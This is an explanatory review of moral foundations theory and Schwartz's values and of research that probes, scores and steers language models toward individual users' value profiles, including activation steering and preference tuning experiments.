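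Brain imaging gives some support to a compromise. Different moral concerns activate overlapping brain regions, but researchers can still use the pattern of activity to distinguish the concerns.

### Directions inside language models

Researchers can inspect a language model much more closely than a brain. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in seven pairs of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version of it trained further to follow instructions.

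For each of the original five foundations, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of them written by another language model and checked by people. They averaged the activations for the care scenarios, say, and subtracted the average for scenarios about breaches of mere convention. The result is a care direction. The model's activations for any new text then have a score along it:

s = v · h

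Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations at the end of the text.

Yu and colleagues checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labelled posts scored higher than the baseline, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The directions therefore match human perception, but only loosely. Given one post labelled as authority and one baseline text, the authority direction scores the labelled post higher about 61% of the time in the median base model, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the figure is 56%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer separated the texts best.

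The evidence that the directions affect behaviour is stronger. Yu and colleagues added multiples of each direction to a model's activations while it answered the revised questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the relevant score rose steadily as they added more and fell as they subtracted more. On a general-knowledge test, none of the 11 models they checked lost more than 2.25 percentage points at these strengths. Pushing a model from authority towards care should also have made it describe itself as more liberal, but this happened in only 4 of the 14 models.

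*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies six moral foundations, including liberty, in three base models from the OLMo family. The dataset has 40 sentence pairs per foundation, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one on the same topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates moral from neutral sentences using the models' activations, and used the probe's weights as that foundation's direction.

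The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across pairs of the six foundations, it averaged 0.26 in the smallest model, compared with 0.013 for six other concepts, such as tense and grammaticality. The foundations are therefore distinct but have something in common. This may be moral content, but Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out emotional tone.

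If the theory is right about the two groups, directions within a group should be more alike than directions in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, with liberty counted as individualising. In one middle layer of the smallest model, the published cosines average about 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the formal test was underpowered. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10, and even a perfect result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The observed p-values in this model were 0.40 or higher, and the predicted grouping never ranked above fourth of the ten.

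| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from three developers | 3, from one developer |
| Foundations | 5 | 6, including liberty |
| Separate directions? | Yes, but loyalty and authority nearly merge | Yes, with a shared component |
| Predicted two groups? | No | No sign, in a weak test |
| Place of sanctity | Far from the rest in 12 of 14 models | Often paired with care |

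The studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable, but their appendix reports that loyalty and authority lie close together in all 14 models and that fairness is nearer to authority than to care in 12. The same two patterns appear in the layer of the OLMo model described above, though the differences there are small. The studies disagree mainly about sanctity. They used different texts and ways of finding directions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

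A model with good internal directions for the moral foundations may still classify moral content poorly. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models including GPT-4o label the foundations in 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, reached 0.836 for detecting hate speech but stayed below 0.35 for moral categories. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

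### From a model to a mind

A language model could learn separate directions for the moral foundations under either pluralism or the harm theory, although Yu and colleagues present their results as support for pluralism. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write about loyalty and purity whether they were born with those concerns or learned them from their parents. The text also includes decades of psychology research, and probably the questionnaire itself.

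The researchers also chose the labels, and a successful probe doesn't show that its label is a moral foundation. In Reblitz-Richardson's control experiment, probes for tense and grammaticality worked perfectly at their best layers. A similar search would presumably find directions for the twelve zodiac signs, since astrologers write differently about each one. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the moral sentences in the largest model without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

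Separate directions don't refute the harm theory either. Texts about burns and texts about bankruptcy would also have separate directions, although both describe harm, and a component shared by all six foundations is roughly what Schein and Gray would expect. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their findings don't show how moral concerns originate in people.

Models' choices reflect culture too. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models on 1,079 dilemmas with six options each, one per foundation. The models mostly chose care and fairness and seldom chose sanctity or loyalty, much like people in rich Western democracies. The answers also depended on the format. GPT-4o rarely picked the sanctity option from a list, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was the only option. An assistant that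 used its own moral leanings to guess what it didn't know about a user would tend to assume a Western user, and its guesses would change with how the question was posed.

### The foundations as a prior

Regardless of where the concerns came from, the score s provides a ready-made φ, which the proposal based on Panksepp's emotions lacked. A designer could score each option on every foundation and learn a person's weights from her choices.

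The near-merger of loyalty and authority would be a problem when the two conflict. Suppose a woman finds out that her brother has robbed a shop and has to decide whether to tell the police. Loyalty and authority pull her in opposite directions, but if the two scores rise and fall together, the assistant can learn roughly how much she cares about both combined and little about which matters more to her. Yao and colleagues' result for sparse learning has the same limitation, since it requires features that aren't too strongly correlated.

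None of these four studies of language models used the foundations as a prior for learning an individual's values, so they can't show whether the foundations help with that. A direct test would give several learners the same few dozen moral judgements from each person and compare how well they predict that person's other judgements. One learner would use the foundations, another Curry's seven rules, and a third perceived harm alone. A fourth should use as many arbitrary directions from the same model as there are foundations, because any short list reduces the number of examples needed. The test would be evidence that the foundations' content helps only if the learner using them predicted better than the fourth.

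## Schwartz's circle of basic values

Moral foundations theory gives a learner a list of dimensions but is a poor guide to how people's weights on them vary together. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built his 1992 theory of basic values around such patterns. His list also extends beyond morality to pleasure, excitement and success, so it covers more of what an assistant has to weigh when it books a holiday or suggests a job.

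Schwartz defines values as broad goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Schwartz (2022) traces ten of them to three requirements that people face everywhere, which are meeting their biological needs, coordinating with one another, and ensuring the survival and welfare of their groups. This derivation is looser than Curry's, which started from particular games, because someone could accept all three requirements and still arrive at eight values or fourteen.

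Schwartz would probably not object, because he thinks values blend into one another like the colours on a colour wheel. In 1992 he called his division of the circle "arbitrary" and expected a better one to replace it. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into nineteen values.

| Value | What someone who prizes it wants | Narrower values in the 2012 version |
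|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Thought, action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal, societal |
| Tradition | To keep up cultural and religious customs | |
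| Conformity | To avoid upsetting people or breaking rules | Rules, interpersonal |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | Dependability, caring |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |

The other two are face and humility. Face means protecting one's public image and falls between power and security. Humility falls between conformity and the two values that concern other people's welfare.

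The table lists the values in the order of Schwartz's original circle, so universalism, at the bottom, is next to self-direction, at the top. A single action can often serve neighbouring values, but an action that serves one value tends to frustrate those on the opposite side. For example, a student who defies a teacher expresses self-direction and perhaps stimulation, but violates conformity. Schwartz also groups the values by whether they concern oneself or others, and by whether people pursue them to grow or to protect themselves from threats.

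In the weighted-sum model, the circle is a claim about Σ. It predicts that people who give a large weight to one value tend to give large weights to its neighbours and small ones to its opposites.

### From portraits to a profile

Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a set of short descriptions of people. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* quotes one that begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him". In the latest version, respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the nineteen values, and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The portraits don't mention values explicitly, because many people have never put their own values into words.

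A woman's raw score for a value is the average of her three ratings. Researchers then centre the score by subtracting her average rating across all 57 portraits. Suppose Ann averages 5.0 overall and 5.3 for security, while Beth averages 3.7 overall and 4.7 for security. Ann has the higher raw score, but her centred score is only +0.3, compared with Beth's +1.0. Ann seems to agree with most of the portraits, whereas security stands out among Beth's values. Centring removes differences in how people use the scale. It also suits Schwartz's view that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and so on how important each value is relative to the others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses profiles of centred scores to tailor a language model's advice.

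Negative centred scores can mislead when used as reward weights. A score of −0.5 for hedonism means that pleasure matters less to a person than her other values do on average, not that she dislikes it. An assistant that treats −0.5 as a weight will conclude that, other things equal, she would rather have a dull dinner than a delicious one. Subtracting a constant c from every weight changes the reward for an option x from R(x) to R(x) − c Σ φ_k(x). This leaves her preferences unchanged only when the options have the same total score across all the values. Centred scores can therefore help predict trade-offs between values, but not whether someone wants more or less of a thing.

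Centring also creates some of the opposition between values, because scores that sum to zero can't all rise together. If nineteen equally variable values were uncorrelated, centring alone would give them an average correlation of −1/18, or about −0.06. This would not create a circle, since it affects every pair equally. But the conflict is mostly about which values take priority. When Schwartz and colleagues analysed uncentred answers and allowed for people's general tendency to agree, the 171 pairs of values had an average correlation of +0.18 among those who used the six-point scale.

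### How well the circle travels

To test the circle, researchers correlate people's scores on every pair of values and draw a map that places strongly correlated values close together. The method, multidimensional scaling, doesn't impose any particular order on the values, so the predicted order could fail to appear.

One part of the predicted order failed in a 2012 study by Schwartz and colleagues, which collected answers from 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. Most of the nineteen values appeared roughly where the theory placed them, but benevolence and universalism swapped places in every sample, except for one part of universalism in three samples. Benevolence was next to self-direction, and universalism was on the side nearer conformity.

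Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, report a much larger test with 53,472 people and 32 language versions. When they combined the groups with equal weight, all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. There are about three million billion ways to arrange nineteen values around a circle, so chance can't explain this. However, the predicted order had changed since 2012 to put benevolence next to self-direction, as the earlier data had suggested. The new data were a fair test of that correction, but a programmer who had hard-coded the 2012 order in a system would have had two values in the wrong places.

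Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's map with the combined one, using a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match. They counted anything above 0.90 as a match and anything below 0.85 as a clear mismatch. All 49 groups matched on the axis from social to personal concerns. On the axis from growth to self-protection, 40 matched, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines were clear mismatches. This comparison measures how closely the groups resemble their own average, but it does not show that all nineteen values were in the right order in each group.

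The fit on the second axis was better in more developed countries, correlating at 0.48 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. A related problem was that the standard model of achievement and the two kinds of power met all the criteria for fit in only 22 of the 49 groups, and did worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is precarious, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. Another possibility is that the questionnaire works less well in some places. The Ghanaian sample, for example, answered it in English. For a learner, the first explanation would mean that Σ really differs between countries, and the second that only the measurements do.

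Most of the groups were convenience samples, and many had an average age in the low twenties, so the study covers many countries but represents their populations less well. Results can also vary within a country. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes earlier attempts to validate the theory in China as inconsistent, although the Chinese sample in the 49-group study matched on both axes.

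The study also provides some information about μ, the weights of a typical person. In the median group, caring for people close to oneself had a centred score of +0.79, and dominance over others had −1.40. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism generally ranked highest, and tradition and power lowest. But Schwartz and Cieciuch could not establish that the same score means the same strength of feeling everywhere. If Greeks score higher than Finns on tradition, they may care more about it, or they may just read the portraits differently. A designer can therefore use the data to rank values within a population, but not to compare how much two populations care about a given value.

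### Twins and the origin of the circle

People who share the circle still rank its values very differently, and twin studies suggest that genes are part of the reason. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews the published twin studies of values, most of which point to a genetic contribution. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The environment that family members share generally had a weaker effect.

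Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, added parents to the usual design. They studied eight of the values in 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and surveyed 388 of the mothers and 249 of the fathers. Children resembled their parents mainly because of shared genes, and Kandler and colleagues found no evidence that parental influence added to the resemblance. This fits what Miller reported about political and religious attitudes.

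The largest source of differences in the study was environment that family members do not share. Part of this is probably measurement error, which the model counts as unshared environment. The children's scores had an average reliability of 0.71, which implies that about 29% of the variation was error. The effects of genes and culture can also be hard to separate. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that in one classic model, if parents pass on culture in the same proportion as genes, the two effects cannot be distinguished without data on adopted or fostered children.

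None of these estimates explains why the values form a circle. The children's map looked much like their parents', except for the position of hedonism. The pattern therefore appears by primary school, but by age nine children have had years to learn from experience that acting on one value can conflict with acting on another.

Schwartz's explanation relies on such conflicts. People everywhere have limited time and money, and some actions rule out others. These constraints could produce a similar circle in every society even if values had no inborn arrangement. Evolution could instead have built opposing motives into the brain, much as Byrnes expects to find two groups of cells for friend and enemy. The questionnaire's wording may also contribute, since anyone who says she resembles a person who wants to be wealthy is likely to say the same about a person who wants the power that money brings.

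The cause of a conflict between two values matters to a learner when circumstances change. If stimulation and security conflict mainly because adventure is risky and expensive, the conflict should weaken for a rich woman with good insurance. Her wealth should make less difference if the conflict is inborn.

### What one answer reveals

The following prior is an illustration with convenient numbers, not a published method. It places nine values 40 degrees apart around a circle, in the order self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (combined), security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Conformity and tradition share a sector because Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio found that the two did not form separate regions on the map (*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, 2018).

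Let each weight be a person's departure from the population average, so that the prior expects zero for every value. If θ_j is the angle of value j, the prior covariance of two weights is

Σ_jk = cos(θ_j − θ_k)

Each weight then has a variance of 1. Neighbouring values have a covariance of 0.77, values 80 degrees apart are almost unrelated, and values on opposite sides of the circle are strongly negatively related.

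Suppose an assistant observes a man's weight on power once, as +1, with a noise variance of 0.5. With a normal prior, its new estimate for value k is

E[w_k] = cos(θ_k − θ_power) / (1 + 0.5)

| Value | Angle from power | New estimate | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0° | +0.67 | 0.33 |
| Security, achievement | 40° | +0.51 | 0.61 |
| Conformity with tradition, hedonism | 80° | +0.12 | 0.98 |
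| Benevolence, stimulation | 120° | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| Universalism, self-direction | 160° | −0.63 | 0.41 |

The estimate for power is +0.67 instead of +1 because the assistant attributes part of the reading to noise. The assistant hasn't asked the man about universalism, but it now estimates that he cares less about it than most people do. If it had assumed that the nine weights were independent, its other eight estimates would still be zero.

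The table also helps the assistant choose its next question. The first answer has already removed more than half of the uncertainty about universalism, so the assistant would learn more by asking about hedonism or conformity, where almost all the uncertainty remains.

This prior is most useful when the assistant has few observations, or when they all come from one part of life. An employer's scheduling assistant, for example, may see many choices that involve achievement and none that involve the environment. The prior is much less useful once someone has completed the questionnaire, because the assistant then has three answers for every value.

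The cosine prior imposes a hard constraint, even though it is written as probabilities. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, two numbers determine all nine weights. Every profile it allows has the form w_k = A cos(θ_k − m), a single wave with its peak at angle m and its trough opposite. By the d/n rule for sampling error, learning two numbers instead of nine should take less than a quarter of the comparisons. But the learner cannot represent a man who puts equally large weights on power and universalism and average weights on everything else, whatever answers he gives.

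A designer can soften the constraint by multiplying every covariance between different values by 0.5 and leaving the variances at 1. Each weight then has one part that follows the circle and another, equally large, that belongs to that value alone. The same answer about power would raise the estimate for security to +0.26 and lower the one for universalism to −0.31, and with enough further answers the learner could reach any profile. The weaker version is also more realistic, because a covariance of −0.94 makes power and universalism almost exact opposites, a far stronger opposition than the circle requires. The designer should estimate the multiplier from data on the population the assistant will serve, and might well choose a smaller one in Ghana than in Germany.

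The positions of the values also need checking. Schwartz's theory fixes their order but not the distances between them, and in the 49-group data they cluster slightly within broad groups of values. The illustration also uses the older order. If benevolence and universalism were swapped, as in the recent data, the answer about power would lower the estimate for benevolence to −0.63 and the estimate for universalism only to −0.33. This change alone would make the assistant expect the man to be less devoted to his family and friends.

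Even an accurate Σ describes a tendency across a population, and an individual may not follow it. Suppose the assistant recorded +1 for power because the man had asked for a promotion, but he wanted the money to pay for his mother's care. Under the original prior, the assistant lowers its estimate of his benevolence from 0 to −0.33, even though he asked for the promotion to help her. Without the circle, it would have misjudged only his interest in power.

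## Schwartz's values as targets for language models

A learner can use Schwartz's circle to guess what a person cares about, but most researchers who have applied the theory to language models use it to specify which values a model's answers should express. They need a way to score an answer on each value, and then a way to move the answers towards the values of a particular person or group.

### Placing answers in a value space

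In an early attempt at Microsoft Research Asia, *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) objected to the usual practice of training models against a list of known risks, such as insults and breaches of privacy, because such a list misses risks nobody has thought of yet. They proposed placing every answer in a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of Schwartz's original values, and moving the model's answers towards a chosen point.

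The first version of their dataset has 5,000 answers to 2,500 questions, most of which testers wrote to provoke harmful replies. Each answer has a mark for each of 58 narrow value items: +1 if the answer supports the item, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. These marks are then converted into marks on the ten values. GPT-4 annotated every answer with five different prompts, and a majority vote decided the result. Three people with master's degrees in psychology then corrected the cases where the five runs agreed least.

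One question asks how much hitmen cost. An answer warning that hiring one is illegal gets +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer giving a price range gets −1 for conformity and security but +1 for achievement, apparently because it does what the user asked. In Schwartz's questionnaire, achievement means a person's wish to succeed by society's standards, so the word has a somewhat different meaning here.

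Yao, Yi and colleagues then trained smaller models to assign the marks automatically. The best, based on Llama 2, agreed with the dataset's labels 83.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.5% for hedonism but only 63.0% for benevolence. Hedonism rarely comes up in questions about crime, so a model that always answered "no connection" would probably do well on it too. All five models they trained scored within a point of one another on hedonism, although they differed greatly in size.

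To align a model, a developer would choose a target and reduce the distance between it and the model's answers. The target could come from experts, a national survey or one user's questionnaire. Suppose the target is +1 for conformity, security and benevolence and 0 for everything else, and we measure distance as the sum of the squared differences. The warning about hitmen matches the target exactly, so its distance is 0, while the price list's distance is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The first version of the paper describes this step but does not test it.

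A fixed target works less well for ordinary questions. The answer to "How long should I boil an egg?" is eight minutes, which is unrelated to any of the ten values and so is at a distance of 3 from the target. A model could get closer by adding a warning about boiling water and a wish that the whole family enjoys the egg. To prevent this, a system has to decide which values a question involves before it steers the answer.

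### Choosing two values for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that step. They use centred scores from the 57-item questionnaire, which give each user a profile u with nineteen numbers. When a question arrives, a language model gives each value v a relevance score r of 1 if the value is central to the question, 0.5 if it is partly involved and 0 if it is not involved. The system then calculates

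s_v = u_v × r_v

and picks the two values with the highest s. If every r is 0, as it should be for the egg, the system leaves the answer alone.

In one of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's examples, the user has won a funded six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors. Twice a week the user also coordinates medicine deliveries and lifts for three elderly neighbours, and takes the late-evening feed for a sister's newborn twins. The user's profile strongly favours achievement, self-direction and power over resources, moderately favours dependability and is about average on caring. Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not publish the numbers for this case, so those below are invented to fit the description.

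| Value | Profile u | Relevance r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +1.3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| Self-direction in action | +1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Dependability | +0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Power over resources | +1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Caring | +0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Societal security | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The system picks achievement and self-direction, as it did in the real case. It then tells the model that this person strongly values both, and that societal security, which is relevant but has a negative score, is a lower priority. The model advised staying at home when it had no information about the user, but leaned towards the residency when its prompt included the two values.

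In the weighted sum, each option has its own score on each value, but in this rule r records only whether a value is at stake. The rule therefore determines which values to emphasise, but the language model still has to work out which option serves achievement and which serves dependability before recommending one.

Keeping only two values can also make a close decision look easy. Suppose the same person had scores of +1.15 for dependability and +1.1 for caring. The values favoring the residency would total 2.5, or slightly more with power over resources, and those favoring staying would total 2.25. The rule would still pick achievement and self-direction, and the prompt would include no values from the other side. Because the prompt also includes an instruction to take a clear side, the user would get confident advice even though her values only slightly favor the residency. The problem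 is worse because advice tailored to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive to that person, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge.

They limited the choice to two values because steering with more tended to weaken the effect of each and make the text less coherent. That reason makes sense for the methods that alter the model's internal activity. A prompt can include more values, but they kept the same limit there to make the comparison fair.

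The rule also gives an odd result when a question involves only values that a person ranks below their own average. Every relevant value then has a negative s, while the irrelevant ones have an s of 0, so the rule, taken literally, would steer the answer towards two irrelevant values. This should be uncommon in dilemmas that involve several values, and a designer could easily prevent it by ranking only the relevant values.

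### Three ways to change the answer

The simplest method puts the two values in the prompt with short definitions. The second method, activation steering, works much as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiments on moral foundations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh got each value's direction from pairs of answers to the same dilemma, one that expresses the value and one that does not. While the model writes, the system adds the directions for the two chosen values to the activations in the model's middle and later layers.

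The third method changes the model's weights by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each value. The training uses direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in a pair, with about 137 pairs per value. The system then loads the adapters for the two chosen values.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT models write up to twelve first-person dilemmas for each of 132 pairs of values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. After filtering, 1,501 dilemmas remained. They used most of these for training and kept 132, one per pair, for the final test.

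The profiles came from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who completed the questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 of them, eight for each of the 19 possible highest values, and chose profiles within each group that were as different as possible. This is a good way to test whether a method works for unusual people, but the average result is not what a typical user would get. For example, people who value dominance above everything else are rare, but they make up one nineteenth of the test.

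Each method was run on all 132 dilemmas for every profile, so each produced 20,064 answers. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by 2026 standards. Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. Rank agreement is the correlation between the order of those ratings and the order of the same values in the user's profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

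| What the system used | Rank agreement | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile, in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two chosen values, in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The same prompt with activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The same prompt with preference tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

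Demographic details made almost no difference. They may still contain some information about values, but this model did not use it to give more suitable advice. A developer who asked for age and political party instead of using a 57-item questionnaire would have gained almost nothing on this measure.

Giving the model all nineteen values worked less well than giving it two. In the residency example, the full-profile answer mentions "face-to-face relationships" as a lower priority for the user. This is not one of Schwartz's values, and seems to be a misreading of "face", the wish to protect one's public image. A shorter prompt gives a small model fewer chances to make this kind of mistake.

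However, the shorter prompt may have done better mainly because of its sentence about lower priorities, rather than because it chose the relevant values. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the prompt without that sentence, on half as many answers, rank agreement fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost exactly the level of the full profile. The prompt apparently had to state which values should give way, as well as what the person cares about most.

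The pattern held on two other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the targeted prompt reached 0.354 and the full profile 0.214. With Qwen3-8B, the targeted prompt alone reached 0.541, and preference tuning raised that only to 0.593. A model that follows instructions well may therefore gain little from methods that take more compute.

Stronger steering reduced the quality of the reasoning, especially with activation steering. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that the value directions may interfere with each other when the system adds two of them.

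### Whose values are hardest to serve

The methods worked best for people who put concern for others first and worst for those who put self-enhancement first, meaning power, wealth and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's original training caused this difference, since developers train chatbots to be cautious and considerate.

The results for Qwen show separately where each group started and how far it moved. Each figure is the rank agreement for users whose highest value is the one listed.

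| Highest value | No information | Preference tuning and prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal concern | 0.17 | 0.68 | +0.51 |
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.52 | +0.56 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.47 | +0.39 |

Before any steering, the answers were slightly at odds with the priorities of the people who most valued dominance. Steering moved those answers as far as it moved the answers for people who valued universal concern, but from a worse starting point. The same was true of Gemini with the targeted prompt, where the change was +0.34 for dominance and +0.27 for universal concern. The word "steer" is therefore a little misleading for dominance, because most of the gap existed before steering. However, steering did change the answers less for achievement than for the other values.

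A developer might not want to close the gap completely. A woman who values wealth deserves financial advice that takes this seriously, and there seems little reason for her assistant to keep suggesting that she volunteer. The case for serving a man who values control over other people is weaker, because the results will affect those people. Schwartz's theory describes both values without ranking them, so the method doesn't rank them either.

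### Who judged the answers

This study relied heavily on GPT models at every stage. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote the dilemmas, three GPT models filtered them and labelled their values, and GPT-4o expanded the short answers into the ones used for preference tuning. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly the final answers expressed each value, and GPT-4o rated their reasoning. The models that gave the advice came from other developers, so no model rated its own answers. But an adapter trained on answers that GPT-4o wrote in the style of an achievement-minded adviser could score well with GPT-4o-mini partly because both GPT models associate that style with achievement.

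The relevance scores are also used twice, to help select the values the system should aim for and the values that count in the evaluation. If the classifier misses a value that matters to a user, the system will not aim for it and the final score will not reflect the omission.

In one study, Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked the automatic ratings by having 51 participants read answers generated with and without the targeted prompt and rate their emphasis on particular values from 1 to 6. The two chosen values averaged 4.44 without personalisation and 4.62 with it, a rounded difference of 0.19 that was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The emphasis on other values hardly changed. People could therefore detect the steering towards the intended values, but the effect was small. The participants' ratings correlated at 0.48 with the automatic rater's.

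This study included only the prompt, partly to keep changes in style from affecting the ratings. Preference tuning produced the best automatic scores, but no human evaluation checked whether its answers express the right values. A second study included preference tuning but asked people only about the quality of the reasoning. They rated the tuned answers at 3.88, while the automatic judge gave them 3.41. That is reassuring for the method, though people agreed very little with one another on this question (a kappa of 0.10) and not much more with the judge (0.21).

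Poole and Jahanbakhsh deliberately did not ask participants whether the advice suited them, because people may like an answer for its tone or length. They also say that they are not trying to predict what users would choose. Their experiment therefore shows that an answer can reflect the results of a questionnaire, but not whether people with those results want such answers, which matters more for an assistant.

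It is also unclear how often the problem comes up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a classifier to search 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. It found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a conflict between values from different parts of the circle. They stress that this is a quarter of the advice requests, but it is about one in 430 of all the messages. However, conflicts may emerge later in a conversation or in requests not phrased as a search for advice.

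### Controlling how strongly a value appears

The targeted prompt describes a person as strongly holding the two chosen values whether her score is +1.3 or +0.2, so it doesn't convey the difference in strength. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can express a value to a specified degree.

It is difficult to measure how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. The common method is to ask a language model for a rating. Kim and colleagues asked several models to rate the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). The highest and lowest ratings of a text were 7.1 points apart on average, and in 48% of cases the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Rewording the prompt changed a rating by 3.6 points on average. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used direct ratings from a single model, on a different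 scale, so their scores may depend more on the choice of model than their decimal places suggest.

Models agree better when they compare texts. Kim and colleagues therefore had them rank texts by how strongly each supports a value, and fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the rankings. For two texts, it gives

P(A ranks above B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

where θ is the strength of the value in each text. This is the same formula as the Boltzmann model of the tea drinker, with texts in place of drinks. If θ is 1 for A and 0 for B, a judge should rank A higher about 73% of the time. For longer rankings, the formula applies repeatedly, first to the choice of the top text and then to the choice among those that remain.

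To score a new answer, a judge ranks it several times against texts of known strength, and the system finds the θ that best fits the rankings. The method reduced the typical gap between models from 7.1 points to 2.8, and disagreements about direction from 48% to 29%. Its scores also matched human labels more closely. But the system estimates θ separately for each value, so +5 for security is not the same amount as +5 for hedonism. A designer can't put these scores directly into a weighted sum and expect the weights to be comparable.

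Kim and colleagues then asked ten models to answer 500 prompts as someone who either endorses or rejects a particular value, slightly or strongly. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed their answers a lot in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed theirs much less, and they barely reduced their support for benevolence and universalism even when told to reject those values strongly. Gemma 3 was also the judge in these tests. Kim and colleagues chose it because its rankings showed less bias than those of other models, but a different judge should check its own high score. Newer models may behave differently.

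The results also differed between values. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism was easy to increase but hard to reduce. Security mostly moved down, because the answers already expressed so much of it that there was little room to add more. An instruction to value something slightly can therefore have quite different effects depending on the value and on how strongly the model already expresses it.

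Asking for several values at once also distorted the results, though two similar values combined roughly as expected. When two values opposed each other, one tended to dominate. For example, models told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism often reduced one sharply and left the other nearly unchanged. With five values at different strengths, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the result. When that value was universalism, also telling the model to strongly reject benevolence did little more than move benevolence towards neutral.

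This matters most for people with unusual combinations of values. The cosine prior in the previous section could not represent a man who cares equally about power and universalism. A language model can at least receive an instruction that names both values. But if the model treats them as opposites, it may give him advice suited to someone who cares about only one.

### Side effects on other values

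Steering a model towards one value may also change its other values. For example, an assistant steered to value security more might also come to value tradition more. An evaluation that measured only security would count the steering as a success.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *VALUE ALIGNMENT TAX*, try to measure such effects. Their dataset has 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value and an action that expresses or suppresses the value, with situations set in twelve countries. A model rates the actions before and after steering, and the ratings show how much its support for each of Schwartz's ten values changed in each situation. The gain is the average change in support for the value the developer targeted. The side effect on another value is the average change in support for that value, divided by the size of the gain. If the target is security, and support for it rises by 0.20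 while support for tradition rises by 0.05, the side effect on tradition is 0.25.

Some side effects don't show up in averages. If support for tradition rises in half of the situations and falls equally in the other half, its average change is zero. Chen and Shen therefore also correlate the changes in every pair of values across situations, which shows, for example, whether tradition rises in the same situations where security rises most. They combine the correlations into a single figure for the whole system, which they call the tax, and report that interventions with similar gains can have quite different taxes.

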